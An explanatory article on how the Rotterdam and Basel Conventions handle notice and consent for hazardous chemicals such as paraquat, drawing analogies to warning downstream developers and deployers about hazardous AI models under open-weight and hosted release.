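# Notifying downstream parties about hazardous AI models without prohibiting them

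## What does it mean to notify without prohibiting?

Hazard notification is the duty or practice of warning others that a product is dangerous without forbidding its sale or use. Governments have relied on it most in the chemicals trade, where a country may ban a pesticide on its own farms but still let its factories export it, as long as it tells the importing country about the ban. The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 treaty, made that practice a legal duty. It has 165 parties, according to *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (Chasek, 2023). Developers who find that an AI model can do serious damage face a similar choice. They can withhold the model, or release it and warn the people who adopt it.

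Such a notice usually gives only basic information. *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri, 1988) describes US rules of the 1980s that required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to identify the chemical, summarise the action it had taken, name an official who could answer questions and enclose the published legal text. The importing country then decided how to respond.

### From public notice to ban

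Measures against a hazardous product range from a published warning to an outright ban. Mehri's scale of export rules starts lower, with *caveat emptor* (let the buyer beware), under which the exporter doesn't have to warn the buyer.

The weedkiller paraquat shows what each measure requires in practice. Swallowing a small amount can kill a person, and there is no antidote, according to *India bans Paraquat Dichloride, one of the world's most toxic herbicides* (The New Indian Express). A hypothetical AI equivalent is a language model whose developer trained it to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, then found that a little further training by someone else removes the refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) raises this possibility.

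Public notice is the mildest measure. A regulator publishes what it knows about paraquat and how it has responded, and an AI developer posts its test results on its website. Publishing this information costs little, but nobody can be sure who reads it.

To notify named recipients, the sender needs a list of their addresses. US law required the EPA to write to every government whenever it cancelled or suspended a pesticide's registration. A country that bans paraquat would do the same, and the AI developer would need a contact at every firm that has a copy of the model or an account to use it. The choice of address also matters. US export notices went to embassies in Washington, and one critic quoted by Mehri complained that they rarely reached officials who could evaluate them.

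A notification rule can also set a deadline by requiring notice before delivery. China bans paraquat at home but exports it, and according to an industry source in the trade publication AgroPages, the rule for manufacturers is that an export notice must go to the importing country with each year's first batch. Under a notice-before-delivery rule, an AI developer would have to send its warning before it opened an account or let a download begin. The United States once required the foreign buyer of a pesticide to sign a statement acknowledging that US law forbade its use. The statement proved that the buyer knew, but it often reached the buyer's government long after the pesticide did, too late for the authorities to intervene.

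Prior informed consent (PIC) gives the recipient a right to refuse. The importing state receives the information and says whether it accepts the product, and the exporting state must make its own firms comply. Much depends on what happens if the importing state doesn't reply. In 1986 the European Commission proposed letting a shipment go ahead if there was no reply within 60 days. Environmental groups called this little more than a notice system, and Mehri agreed, because a ministry with two employees will often fail to reply. In the strict version, the shipment can't go ahead without an answer. Paraquat is not yet subject to PIC under the Rotterdam Convention. Fredrick Otieno, of a Kenyan environmental group, says in Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos* that countries had blocked its listing at six conferences over 12 years. For the AI model, a state would have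 to accept or refuse it before anyone there gained access, and the developer would need a way to keep out users in a state that refused.

Licensing goes further because it limits who can use a product. Anyone who applies paraquat in the United States must be a certified applicator and take training specific to the chemical, according to UGA Cooperative Extension, the University of Georgia's farm advisory service. The EPA's 2021 decision also restricts how paraquat is used. *Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network Calls for State and National Governments*, in The National Law Review, lists the conditions, which include a ban on backpack sprayers and, for most crops, a limit of 350 acres sprayed from the air per applicator in 24 hours. Under a licence for the AI model, someone would check each user's identity and purpose, and could withdraw permission.

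A ban removes the choice, as when India cancelled every registration of paraquat in 2026, joining nearly 70 countries that ban or restrict it. Bans vary in scope. A ban on domestic use still allows exports unless the law also covers them, as West Germany's DDT law did from 1972. The equivalent for the AI model would be to forbid its release, which only helps if nobody has downloaded it yet.

### Who is downstream of an AI model

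Several kinds of organisation may handle an AI model before anyone asks it a question, and its route is less orderly than that of a pesticide, which passes from factory to importer to shop to farm.

A model used in a hospital can have several downstream parties. A hosting platform stores the model's files and supplies them to whoever asks. A second firm downloads the files and fine-tunes the model, training it further on medical text. A third firm uses the model to build an application that drafts clinical notes. The EU's AI Act calls a firm that builds a system on a model a downstream provider. The hospital, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer, and the doctor who reads the draft is the user. The hospital's country is also a downstream party, in effect an importing state, although the model did not pass through customs.

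Williams and colleagues use a narrower term, downstream developer, for anyone who modifies another developer's model, either by fine-tuning it or by adding software that extends what it can do. These developers range from individuals to large corporations around the world, and their number is likely to grow, so any contact list would quickly go out of date. A harder problem is that they can create hazards themselves, sometimes unintentionally, when they improve a model for a legitimate purpose or weaken its safeguards. They may not know enough about the underlying model to notice, and the original developer can hardly foresee every modification. Warnings that only go downstream from the original developer will therefore miss some hazards.

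Unlike everyone else in the example, the patient received neither the model nor a warning, and she may not know that software drafted her notes. The victim of a chemical attack planned with the help of a modified model would be even further removed. Harm to people who neither received the warning nor chose to use the product is third-party harm, and it is common in the pesticide trade. *EU* (2026) reports that people living near farms in Brazil told Human Rights Watch that aircraft had doused them with pesticides. The organisation found that farms often violated federal buffer zone rules with little consequence. An export notice to the government in Brasília helps those people only if the government acts on it.

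### Open weights and hosted access

Whether a developer can notify anybody depends first on how it releases the model. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and get answers. The developer has an account for each customer, normally with a contact address. It can write to all of them, make them acknowledge a warning before they continue, and suspend those who ignore it. But when a firm builds an application on the service, often only that firm knows who the application's users are.

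The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, copy and modify them. A platform may log the first download, but someone can then alter the file, rename it and upload it to another platform, and the developer has no record of who holds it. The developer can publish a warning or attach one to the files, but can't ensure that it stays attached. Pesticide regulators face this problem too. Researchers who surveyed Thailand in the 1980s found imported pesticides on sale in unlabelled plastic bags because somebody had repackaged them between the port and the farm.

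Even so, the chemical regulator has an advantage, because an official can hold up a large cargo. Paraquat for the Indian market came in consignments of 17,000 to 35,000 kilograms, according to trade records reported in Mukherjee's *Centre bans paraquat dichloride herbicide over human health concerns*. Notice before delivery and the right to refuse both require a delivery that someone can stop. Hosted access to a model meets this condition, but open release meets it only until the first download. Williams and colleagues think that the risks from modification may be greater when developers release the weights, so the hazard may well be largest where no one has a list of recipients to notify.

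### Reasons to warn instead of ban

One argument for leaving the decision to the recipient is that a product can be worth its risks in one place and not in another. A pesticide may control a pest that the exporting country does not have. India's agrochemical industry defended paraquat by arguing that it helps farmers cope with labour shortages and lowers the cost of weeding. Recipients also differ in what they can handle safely. A trained applicator in an enclosed cab faces a different risk from a labourer without gloves.

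The argument assumes that someone in the importing country can do the weighing. Unequal capacity is a reason to let recipients decide for themselves, but it also casts doubt on whether they can. In 1986 the chairman of Malaysia's pesticides board said that the board lacked the expertise and equipment to study the effects of toxic pesticides, and in nine years it had not done a single study. When governments debated prior informed consent at the 1989 conference of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the US delegate supported it but warned that it would not solve every problem, since importing countries still had to build the capacity to decide and to control what came in.

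The second argument is sovereignty. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1978 that the United States could not condone exports it knew to be harmful, but also had to respect other nations' right to judge for themselves. West Germany held that export bans infringed importing countries' freedom to weigh risks and benefits, even though it banned DDT exports itself. The argument is weaker when the recipient is a company, because a software firm, unlike a state, cannot claim to decide on behalf of the people a product may harm.

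Supporters of notice also expect states to agree on it more readily, because nobody has to give up a market, but the record is mixed. Parties to the Basel Convention, the treaty on hazardous waste, adopted a ban on shipments from OECD and EU members to most other countries in 1995, and it entered into force only in December 2019, according to Taoufiq-Cailliau, in *Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions*. The Rotterdam Convention took less than six years to enter into force. But the Stockholm Convention, which does prohibit or restrict certain long-lasting pollutants, took three, and it has more parties. At the 2025 conferences, some states blocked a Rotterdam listing for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, although the Stockholm parties had agreed to eliminate it with some exemptions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 May 2025* (2025). The Rotterdam listing would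 only have required information and consent. According to Chasek, many governments read a listing as a ban, or as the first step towards one. Notice is therefore easier to agree on only while governments believe that it won't become a ban.

### The double standard

The main objection is that notice can make a trade seem respectable when the exporting country would not tolerate it at home. Human Rights Watch argues that pesticides too dangerous for Europeans are too dangerous for people everywhere, and it wants the EU to stop exporting those it bans. It cites an investigation by two non-governmental groups, Public Eye and Unearthed, which found that such exports rose from about 81,000 tonnes in 2018 to nearly 122,000 in 2024, three quarters of them bound for low- and middle-income countries. *EU chemical firms plan to export 'toxic' pesticides despite pledge* (Niranjan, 2025) explains that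 these figures are for planned exports and come from the export notifications themselves. The increase does not prove that notice encouraged the trade, but it does show that the trade can grow under a system of notice.

The politics of chemical exports provide better evidence for the objection. In 2020 the European Commission promised to end the production for export of chemicals banned in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Deadly Exports* (2024), a campaign group's survey of the lobbying that followed, found that industry proposed reforming the Rotterdam Convention instead. On that account, firms used the existing notice regime to argue against a prohibition.

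In June 2026 the Commission indicated that it would not go ahead with a ban, because a ban would move production outside the EU. Campaigners reply that companies choose whether to move. The paraquat market gives the Commission some support. Syngenta (2026) announced that it would stop making the chemical by the end of June, citing competition from generic producers around the world, so buyers had other sellers. But the availability of other sellers answers only the practical part of the complaint, and doesn't explain why a government should license its own firms to do abroad what it forbids at home.

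A notice regime can partly address the objection. In 1985, experts gave the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) guidelines on hazardous waste under which exporting states should stop a shipment if they were not satisfied that the waste would be managed soundly, even if the importer had consented. Mehri thought that prior informed consent for chemicals might have to move toward a similar rule if corrupt or indifferent officials made consent meaningless. He described accepting the remaining danger as a deliberate choice to sacrifice some safety for sovereignty.

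### How prior informed consent arose

The chemicals regime grew out of this same dispute over double standards. In April 1977 US regulators banned domestic sales of children's sleepwear treated with Tris, a flame retardant found to be carcinogenic. Over more than a year, exporters shipped about 2.4 million of the garments to Asia, Africa and South America. US manufacturers also sold leptophos, a neurotoxic pesticide that the EPA had never registered for domestic use, to 50 countries. Egyptian farmers who used it suffered hallucinations and impaired vision and speech. President Carter signed an order for a uniform system of export notices on 15 January 1981, days before he left office. President Reagan revoked it on 17 February as too burdensome for industry.

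International bodies addressed the matter through voluntary rules. The OECD, a group of industrialised economies, adopted an information exchange in 1984. In 1985 the FAO adopted a voluntary code on pesticides, meant mainly for countries without adequate control schemes of their own. The code's seventh draft included prior informed consent, but the final version left out that provision, although delegates from more than a dozen countries, including Brazil, China and Kenya, had endorsed it.

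The Netherlands started its own voluntary notification scheme for exporters in June 1986. Shell's Dutch company used the procedure eight times for the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin. One country replied that it would stop importing them because it feared industrialised countries would reject its crops over the residues, and Shell stopped exporting them there.

In 1987 the FAO's member states decided to add consent to the pesticide code after all, and UNEP's governing council asked for the same in its London Guidelines on trade in chemicals. Both texts included it from 1989, with the FAO responsible for pesticides and UNEP for other chemicals. During the FAO debate, the Philippines pointed out that only a government's ban or severe restriction triggered the procedure, so a manufacturer who foresaw a ban could withdraw the product at home and keep exporting it without notice. Canada and the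 United States declined to reopen the text.

The Rio Earth Summit of 1992 called for a binding instrument by 2000. According to Hough, the chemical industry had opposed prior informed consent but came to accept it in the early 1990s, after a campaign by the Pesticide Action Network. Negotiations began in 1996. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on 10 September 1998, and it entered into force on 24 February 2004, according to SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency.

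## How does the Rotterdam Convention inform importing countries?

The Rotterdam Convention informs importing countries in two ways. The first is the prior informed consent procedure, which applies when the parties agree to add a chemical to Annex III, the treaty's list. The secretariat sends every government an account of the hazards and asks whether it will accept imports. The second is the export notification, a warning that a country must send to each importing country when it exports a chemical it has banned or severely restricted at home, even if the chemical is not in Annex III. The shipment can go ahead without a reply to this notification.

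Article 4 of the Convention (Rotterdam Convention Secretariat, 2020) requires each party to appoint a designated national authority, an office that receives messages and handles paperwork on the party's behalf, and to give the secretariat the office's name and address. The party must also "seek to ensure" that the office has enough resources, but this duty is weak because a government can meet it and still have a very small office.

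### Consent to imports of a listed chemical

At their conference in Geneva in spring 2025, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention added the pesticide carbosulfan and concentrated formulations of another pesticide, fenthion, to the list of chemicals subject to the consent procedure. Both listings took effect for all parties on 22 October 2025, according to the Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties to the Rotterdam Convention* (2025). In a separate decision at the same meeting, the parties noted that the Convention makes listed chemicals subject to consent and "does not prescribe bans".

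Under Article 7, the conference approves a decision guidance document when it lists a chemical. A committee of experts drafts the document, mostly from what countries reported when they banned or restricted the chemical. Those reports should cover the chemical's properties and uses, the uses each country prohibited or still allows, the country's reasons for acting, the hazards to people and the environment, and any information on alternatives. The document must also describe uses in other categories, so that a country considering a pesticide learns whether factories use the same substance. But the risk evaluations reflect conditions in the countries that acted, so an importing ministry still has to work out whether its own farmers face the same risk.

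The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat sent out the two guidance documents on the day the listings took effect, according to the log of letters in its *Communications*. Article 10 gives each party nine months from that date to reply. The secretariat's *Listing of carbosulfan and fenthion formulations in Annex III* puts the deadline at 21 July 2026.

The reply, or import response, can be a final decision to accept imports, refuse them or accept them on stated conditions. A government that is not ready to make a final decision can send an interim response. In it, the government may give a provisional decision or just say that it is still considering the matter, wants more information or needs help to evaluate the chemical. A response applies only to the category in which the parties listed the chemical. Carbosulfan is on the list as a pesticide, so a refusal would not cover industrial uses. Governments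 may revise their responses later, but they must send the revisions to the secretariat at once.

Thailand's cabinet made its decisions on 14 July 2026, a week before the deadline. Importers of carbosulfan will need a permit, as Thairath Online's *Government Advances Strict Control of Hazardous Chemicals and Transboundary Waste* (2026) reports. Importers of fenthion will need a registration and a permit, and the government plans to classify fenthion as a level 3 hazardous substance within five years. In the treaty's terms, Thailand consented subject to conditions. The government still had to send the decisions to the secretariat. A deputy government spokesperson told MGR Online (2026) that the aim was to protect health and the environment and to build confidence that Thailand follows international standards.

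Thailand, the importing country, chose licensing. That alone doesn't prove that the listing changed Thai policy, because an import response can announce a new control or report an existing one. Article 10 calls for a description of the law behind each final decision, which helps other parties tell whether the control is new.

### Refusing a chemical from every source

Under Article 10(9), a government that refuses to import a listed chemical must at the same time stop imports from every source and stop domestic production for domestic use. If it accepts imports on conditions, the same conditions must apply to all foreign suppliers and to local factories that serve the home market. Thailand, for example, could not require a permit for carbosulfan from one country and exempt imports from another.

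The rule makes it harder to use a health warning as a pretext for protecting local manufacturers. It also discourages a country that produces the chemical from refusing imports, since the government would have to close the home market to its own firms too. A listing can lead to controls on more than trade. From 17 April 2026, Hong Kong's new controls cover the manufacture, sale, supply, possession and use of both pesticides as well as trade in them, according to Enviliance's *Hong Kong Amends Schedule 2 of Pesticides Ordinance under Rotterdam Convention* (2026).

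However, a party that refuses imports of a chemical must end only its own production "for domestic use", so its factories can keep making the chemical for export. The Convention therefore prevents discrimination against foreign sellers but permits the double standard that critics of the trade most object to.

### What the exporting state must do

Each June and December, the secretariat uses the PIC Circular to tell all parties which responses it has received and which governments have failed to reply. By the June 2026 edition, 12 parties had responded on carbosulfan and 10 on fenthion, according to the BRS Secretariat (2026), which serves the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions.

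Article 11 then requires exporting states to pass the responses on to their firms and make those firms comply within six months of the date the secretariat first circulates a response. On request, exporting states must also help importing states obtain more information and manage chemicals safely. These duties apply to all exporting parties, including those that do not restrict the chemical at home.

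The sequence is slow. Thailand announced its decisions after the June circular had appeared, so the December 2026 circular is the earliest regular edition that could include them. Exporting states would then have until June 2027, about 20 months after the listing took effect, to enforce Thailand's conditions on their own firms. In the meantime, Thai officials can enforce their own permit rules at the border. Under Article 11, officials in the exporting country can also stop a shipment before it leaves.

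Those officials need the support of domestic law, and governments take different amounts of time to provide it. New Zealand's cabinet considered an amendment to the country's import and export restrictions in December 2025, according to papers from the Ministry for the Environment. The EU took longer. *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), which updates the EU's lists of controlled exports, is dated 9 June 2026, and the new rules apply from 1 October 2026, according to the consultancy CIRS Group.

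### Export notification without a listing

Under Article 12, a party that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the importing country when its firms export it. This requires no committee, conference or list. Of the Convention's two procedures, only this one is available for paraquat, because the parties have repeatedly failed to list it. The duty applies to less wealthy countries too. The Convention has bound Thailand since February 2004, and a guide from Thailand's Pollution Control Department (2025) explains the obligation for Thai exports.

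The duty begins when a country takes final regulatory action to ban or severely restrict a chemical, meaning that the decision needs no further step. A ban prohibits every use in at least one category, such as pesticides. A severe restriction prohibits virtually every use but still allows some specific ones.

The treaty partly closes the loophole that the Philippines pointed out during the FAO debate. Article 2 also counts a chemical as banned if industry has withdrawn it from the domestic market and there is clear evidence that it did so to protect health or the environment. A company that blames poor sales may still avoid this rule, because regulators would have to show that safety was the real reason.

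The exporting state must send the notification before the first export after its ban or restriction, and before the first export of each later calendar year. China's rule for paraquat exports follows a similar timetable. Later shipments in the same year need no further notice, but the exporting state must send an update if it makes a major change to the ban or restriction.

Annex V of the treaty specifies what each notification must contain:

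- the names and addresses of the national authorities in both countries
- the expected date of export
- the name of the chemical, with a summary of its properties and hazards and of the exporting state's ban or restriction
- the chemical's expected use in the importing country, if known
- precautions that reduce exposure and emissions
- the concentration of the chemical, if the product is a mixture
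- the name and address of the importer
- any other readily available information that would help the importing authority.

Export notifications under the convention are more useful than the American notices of the 1980s because they give the importer's address and the expected date of export. With these, an official can telephone the company or ask customs to look out for the cargo. The treaty doesn't require the exporting state to give the size of the shipment, though EU notifications do include planned quantities.

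The importing state must acknowledge the first notification it receives after a ban. If the exporting state receives no acknowledgement within 30 days, it must send a second notification and make reasonable efforts to ensure that it arrives. Article 12 does not require the exporter to hold the shipment until the importing state replies. A government that objects must use its own import laws to stop the shipment, so a government without such laws is warned of the danger but cannot block it. Governments also seem to have difficulty sending and acknowledging notifications, since in 2025 the parties asked their compliance committee to do further work on the problem.

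Importing authorities may also waive the right to advance notice. If they do, and the country has accepted imports of the chemical, British rules require the exporter to obtain a special reference number, according to *PIC*, a bulletin on the UK regime. Research samples of up to 10 kilograms a year to each importing country also need this kind of number but are otherwise exempt.

Under Article 12(5), export notifications continue after the parties list a chemical and stop only once the importing country has sent its import response and the secretariat has circulated it. A country that has banned carbosulfan and exports it to Thailand must therefore keep notifying the Thai authorities until their response appears in a circular. A government that never responds still receives yearly notifications from exporting countries that have banned the chemical.

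### Labels, safety data and confidentiality

Governments exchange import responses and export notifications, but the people who handle the chemical also need to know what is in the container. Under Article 13, exporting states must require labels on exports of Annex III chemicals and of any chemicals they have themselves banned or severely restricted. The labels must give adequate information about risks to health and the environment. If the chemical is for use at work, the exporter must also send each importer a safety data sheet, a standard document with the latest available information on hazards and handling.

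Labels and data sheets should use at least one official language of the importing country "as far as practicable". A label can follow this rule and still be unreadable to a farm worker who knows only a regional language or never learned to read. Article 13 requires that the data sheet be sent to the importer, but it does not require anyone to pass it on to the shop or the farm. The label is lost when a trader repackages the product.

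The parties encourage the World Customs Organization to assign specific customs codes to listed chemicals. Once a chemical has a code, the exporting state must require the shipping document to show it. Customs officers can then identify the cargo without testing it, as long as the exporter declared it honestly.

Article 14 requires parties to protect confidential information on terms they agree with one another. But it also lists information they may not treat as confidential, so that manufacturers can't use trade secrecy to hide a hazard. The list includes the information in a country's report of its ban, the contents of the safety data sheet, the expiry date, the hazard classification, the safety advice and the summary results of toxicity tests.

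That list includes neither the full test data nor the importer's name. An official may therefore read that a pesticide damaged the nerves of laboratory animals but be unable to see the study and check the conclusion. Outsiders may know that a country exports a banned chemical without knowing who buys it.

### When an importing country does not reply

If a government misses the nine-month deadline, the secretariat must write to ask for a response and, where appropriate, help the government prepare one. Article 11(2) gives some protection to a country that still has not responded, but the protection starts late, lasts one year and has wide exceptions.

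Suppose a country sent no response on carbosulfan by 21 July 2026 and the secretariat first reported the failure in its December 2026 circular. Exporting states would have to stop shipping carbosulfan to that country six months later, in June 2027. The duty would end in June 2028, whether or not the country had replied. Article 11(2) does not restrict exports to the country outside those 12 months.

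Even during that year, exports can continue if the importing country already has the chemical on its register, if it has used or imported the chemical before without taking any action to prohibit its use, or if the exporter asks the country's national authority for explicit consent and receives it. The authority has 60 days to answer such a request. If it does not answer, the exporter has no consent and cannot ship.

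The effect of a country's failure to respond therefore depends on the chemical's history there. If farmers have already used carbosulfan and the government has never acted against it, imports can continue throughout. If the chemical is new to the country, imports are blocked for a year. This gives more protection to countries where nobody yet depends on the product than to those where people are already handling it.

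Under Article 11(2), an interim response without a provisional decision, such as a request for help evaluating carbosulfan, has the same effect as no response. A ministry that needs help would do better to send a provisional refusal with its request, because exporting states must respect a provisional decision.

The Convention falls between treating silence as consent, as the European Commission proposed in 1986, and blocking imports until the country answers. A permanent block would cut farmers off from a product they rely on because an official had failed to return a form. The Convention's one-year block gives the official more time, but a ministry that couldn't decide in the first nine months may not manage it in the next year either. The drafters seem to have thought the rule would seldom matter, since Article 11 refers to parties that fail to respond "in exceptional circumstances", but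 in June 2026, 109 parties had at least one response outstanding.

### The argument over silence in the waste trade

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is stricter than the Rotterdam Convention, and its parties are now arguing about the delays. The exporting side must notify the authorities in advance, a procedure the European Commission calls the cornerstone of the treaty. Under Article 6, the importing country must then consent in writing before the waste can leave, but the article sets no deadline for that country's answer. Countries that the waste only passes through have 60 days to respond, and they can choose to treat silence as consent.

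A strict consent rule protects a country that has no time to examine a request. But if the country never replies, hazardous waste can stay in storage indefinitely, even if the only suitable treatment plant is abroad. At the Basel conference in May 2025, the parties considered a French-led working group's report on such problems. They adopted a decision on, among other things, how authorities decide on notifications, and invited further proposals by 30 September 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

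Delegates returned to the disagreement over silence when they met again in Geneva in June 2026. Down To Earth (2026) reports that Tanzania, speaking for the African Group, asked for clearer rules on how long to wait for a response and when silence could count as consent. The EU supported measures for dealing with countries that do not respond and simpler procedures for waste in transit. In its prepared statements, the Council of the European Union (2026) also stressed electronic processing, which could shorten the delay without changing whether silence counts as consent.

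A group of developing countries raised the question of tacit consent, although consent procedures exist largely to protect such countries from unwanted imports. One likely reason is that countries without specialised treatment plants have to send some of their own hazardous waste abroad, so they also wait for other governments to reply. A clear deadline would help them export this waste, but it could also mean that a shipment was on its way to them because their own government had not answered in time.

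According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), delegates at the June meeting adopted a long decision that sets out the steps for taking forward the options for improving the procedure. They did not settle the matter, and the next conference of the parties will take it up again in Panama in April 2027.

A rule on tacit consent would matter more for waste than for chemicals because waste requires more decisions. Under the Rotterdam Convention, Thailand decides once on carbosulfan, and the answer covers every later shipment until the government changes it. Under the Basel Convention, authorities must keep answering requests as exporters propose new shipments. An office with few staff can fall behind within weeks, and if silence counted as consent, each missed deadline would allow another shipment in.

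## How is a chemical listed, and why do listings stall?

A chemical can reach Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention by two routes. In the first, governments in at least two regions of the world ban or severely restrict it. In the second, a single developing country, or one with an economy in transition, proposes a severely hazardous pesticide formulation, meaning a specific product that has harmed people or the environment there. In both cases, a committee of experts examines the evidence and makes a recommendation. The conference of the parties, which normally meets every two years, then decides by consensus, so any one of the 167 parties can block a listing. In May 2025, the conference considered ten candidates, and objectors blocked eight.

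### From national bans to a recommendation

A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical should notify the secretariat within 90 days of the measure taking effect. The notification goes to the Chemical Review Committee, a body of about 30 experts from member countries. The conference elects them, and they meet once a year. Industry groups, campaigners and other governments attend as observers and may speak. The committee can recommend a chemical for listing once it has approved notifications from two of the Convention's seven regions: Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Near East, North America, and the Southwest Pacific.

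Annex II of the treaty contains the criteria for approving a notification. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025), the committee must consider whether:

- the government acted to protect human health or the environment
- it acted because of a risk evaluation that used recognised scientific methods and took account of conditions in its own country
- the action gives a broad enough basis for an international listing, which depends on whether it should reduce use and risk, whether the reasons for it apply beyond a limited area, and whether international trade in the chemical continues.

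Intentional misuse of a chemical is not enough to justify listing it.

Methyl parathion, an insecticide used on cereals, fruit, vegetables and cotton, shows how long listing can take. It can paralyse breathing, and it harms people who mix and spray it even when they wear protective equipment, according to Down To Earth (2026). Brazil's ban took effect on 14 December 2015. The committee had already accepted a notification from the EU, so it needed only one more from another region.

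Committee members disagreed about exposure when they considered Brazil's notification in September 2025. Some thought Brazil had provided enough evidence, because its documents described people coming into contact with the insecticide and its health agency had found it more toxic to humans than to laboratory animals. Others, including the members from Australia, Canada and India, weren't sure the documents showed how much of it Brazilians had been exposed to. They also questioned Brazil's use of food samples with too much residue. A US observer recalled an earlier committee decision that such samples don't amount to a risk evaluation. Brazil replied that it had also relied on an extensive survey and on the chemical's toxicology. After further talks in a smaller group, the committee accepted the notification and recommended a listing.

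On 16 September 2026, the committee adopted the decision guidance document for methyl parathion and forwarded it to the conference for its meeting in April 2027. Even if every party agrees to list the chemical there, the listing will come more than 11 years after Brazil's ban.

Many chemicals stall before the committee recommends listing them. In September 2025 it reviewed 35 notifications on 18 pesticides and recommended only methyl parathion. It approved EU notifications for chlorothalonil, diazinon, dichlorvos, fenamiphos and methiocarb, but took no further action because it had not approved a notification from a second region for any of them.

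Costa Rica had also acted against chlorothalonil, after the fungicide's breakdown products turned up in groundwater. Critics pointed out that Costa Rica had compared the amounts with a general detection threshold, not a level known to be harmful. The committee set Costa Rica's notification aside. European firms continue to sell the fungicide abroad. Human Rights Watch names it among the EU-banned pesticides exported to Brazil. EU exporters notified shipments of these pesticides totalling 14,644 tonnes in 2024. Because chlorothalonil is not listed, the Convention does not require Brazil's prior consent for shipments of it.

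### What counts as a risk evaluation

Most of the committee's disputes concern the risk evaluation. The treaty's negotiators chose this term over "risk assessment" because an assessment requires data, for example from blood tests, that many governments can't collect. Many committee members look for both a hazard and exposure to it in an evaluation. To show the hazard, a ministry can cite other people's work, such as the World Health Organization's (WHO) classification of pesticides by toxicity. It then has to show that people in its own country were exposed, or probably would be. For this it can use "bridging information", such as evidence of harm in a country that uses the pesticide on the same crop in a similar climate.

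Even this lower standard is hard for some countries to meet. In an FAO project, Mozambique surveyed its farmers and found they were exposed to hazardous pesticides because they didn't wear protective equipment. It banned several products, but the committee rejected its notifications for two of them, methidathion and thiodicarb, because there was no evidence that Mozambique had ever imported them. Members acknowledged that farmers may buy pesticides across a border, which national statistics would miss, but still wanted some sign of use in the country.

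Malaysia banned four pesticides because food samples exceeded the maximum residue limit, the highest amount of a pesticide that may legally remain on food. Several members and industry observers objected that these limits test whether farmers follow good practice, and that a breach does not prove a danger to health. They gave least weight to default limits, the very low limits regulators apply when nobody has set a specific one. CropLife International, which represents pesticide manufacturers, said residues of profenofos, one of the four, would have to reach ten times the international limit to affect health. The Austrian member and the campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) UK thought breaches could count as part of a risk evaluation. The committee postponed its decision on all four to its 2026 meeting.

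The route for severely hazardous formulations has more flexible criteria, so any country can report a dangerous product based on incidents in the field, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026) explains. But in 2025 the committee set aside all three proposals from Laos. Farmers there had reported skin irritation and headaches, which several members considered minor compared with earlier cases. PAN UK replied that the criteria don't mention severity. One of the products, an insecticide, was also not in its original container, and members couldn't tell exactly which formulation the farmers had used. Repackaging can therefore also leave a government without the evidence it needs to propose a listing.

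### The ten candidates of May 2025

At the conference, the secretariat introduces each candidate, and states speak for or against it. If they disagree, the president can propose a contact group, a smaller meeting in which delegates look for a compromise. If that fails, the conference puts the chemical on the agenda of its next meeting. In 2023, a proposal to get around such deadlocks narrowly failed in a vote.

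Earth Negotiations Bulletin and the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025) give the results and the main objections.

| Candidate | Result | States that objected | Grounds they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbosulfan (insecticide) | Listed | None | None |
| Fenthion, concentrated formulations (insecticide) | Listed | None | None |
| Acetochlor (herbicide) | Deferred | Argentina, Guatemala, Iran, Kenya, Malawi, Paraguay, Venezuela | Trade barriers created by certification bodies; no viable alternatives |
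| Chlorpyrifos (insecticide) | Deferred | Belarus, Ecuador, India, Russia | Need for expert consideration; lack of alternatives; criteria not met |
| Chrysotile asbestos (industrial mineral) | Deferred | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe | Lack of evidence on health effects; economic importance |
| Iprodione (fungicide) | Deferred | Argentina, Chile, Ecuador, Guatemala, Iran, Uruguay | No affordable and efficient alternatives; criteria not met |
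| Mercury (industrial chemical) | Deferred | Argentina, Kyrgyzstan, Russia | Another treaty covers it; criteria not met |
| Methyl bromide (fumigant) | Deferred | Iran, Russia; India had reservations | Another treaty covers it; criteria not met |
| Paraquat (herbicide) | Deferred | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay, Uruguay, Venezuela | Listing obstructs trade in practice; criteria not met |
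| Paraquat dichloride formulations | Deferred | Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Paraguay, Venezuela | Evidence came from incorrect use; no viable alternatives; food security |

In the debate of 5 May on paraquat, 28 countries and the EU supported a listing and six countries opposed it, by the count of speakers in Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A few countries can also prevent negotiation. Argentina, Guatemala and Russia objected to sending iprodione to a contact group. Argentina, Mexico, Paraguay and Venezuela objected to sending acetochlor there because, they said, the contact group already had too much work.

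The two chemicals that were listed had also been blocked for years by countries that used them. The parties had agreed in 2015 that the fenthion formulations met the criteria, and the conference listed carbosulfan eight years after the committee recommended it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 May 2025* (2025). In 2025 CropLife still opposed listing carbosulfan and questioned its risk evaluation, but no government took up the objection.

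According to the Council of the European Union, Russia and Belarus blocked Central and Eastern Europe's nominations to the committee at the 2025 conference. The conference therefore elected nobody from that region, which has had no members on the committee since the end of April 2026.

### Chrysotile asbestos

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibrous mineral used mainly in cement products, and breathing in its dust can cause cancer. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the listing criteria. In 2015 they set up a programme of meetings and surveys, and later a working group, to look into the long-blocked listings. The group reported in 2019, but the parties failed to list chrysotile that year and in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

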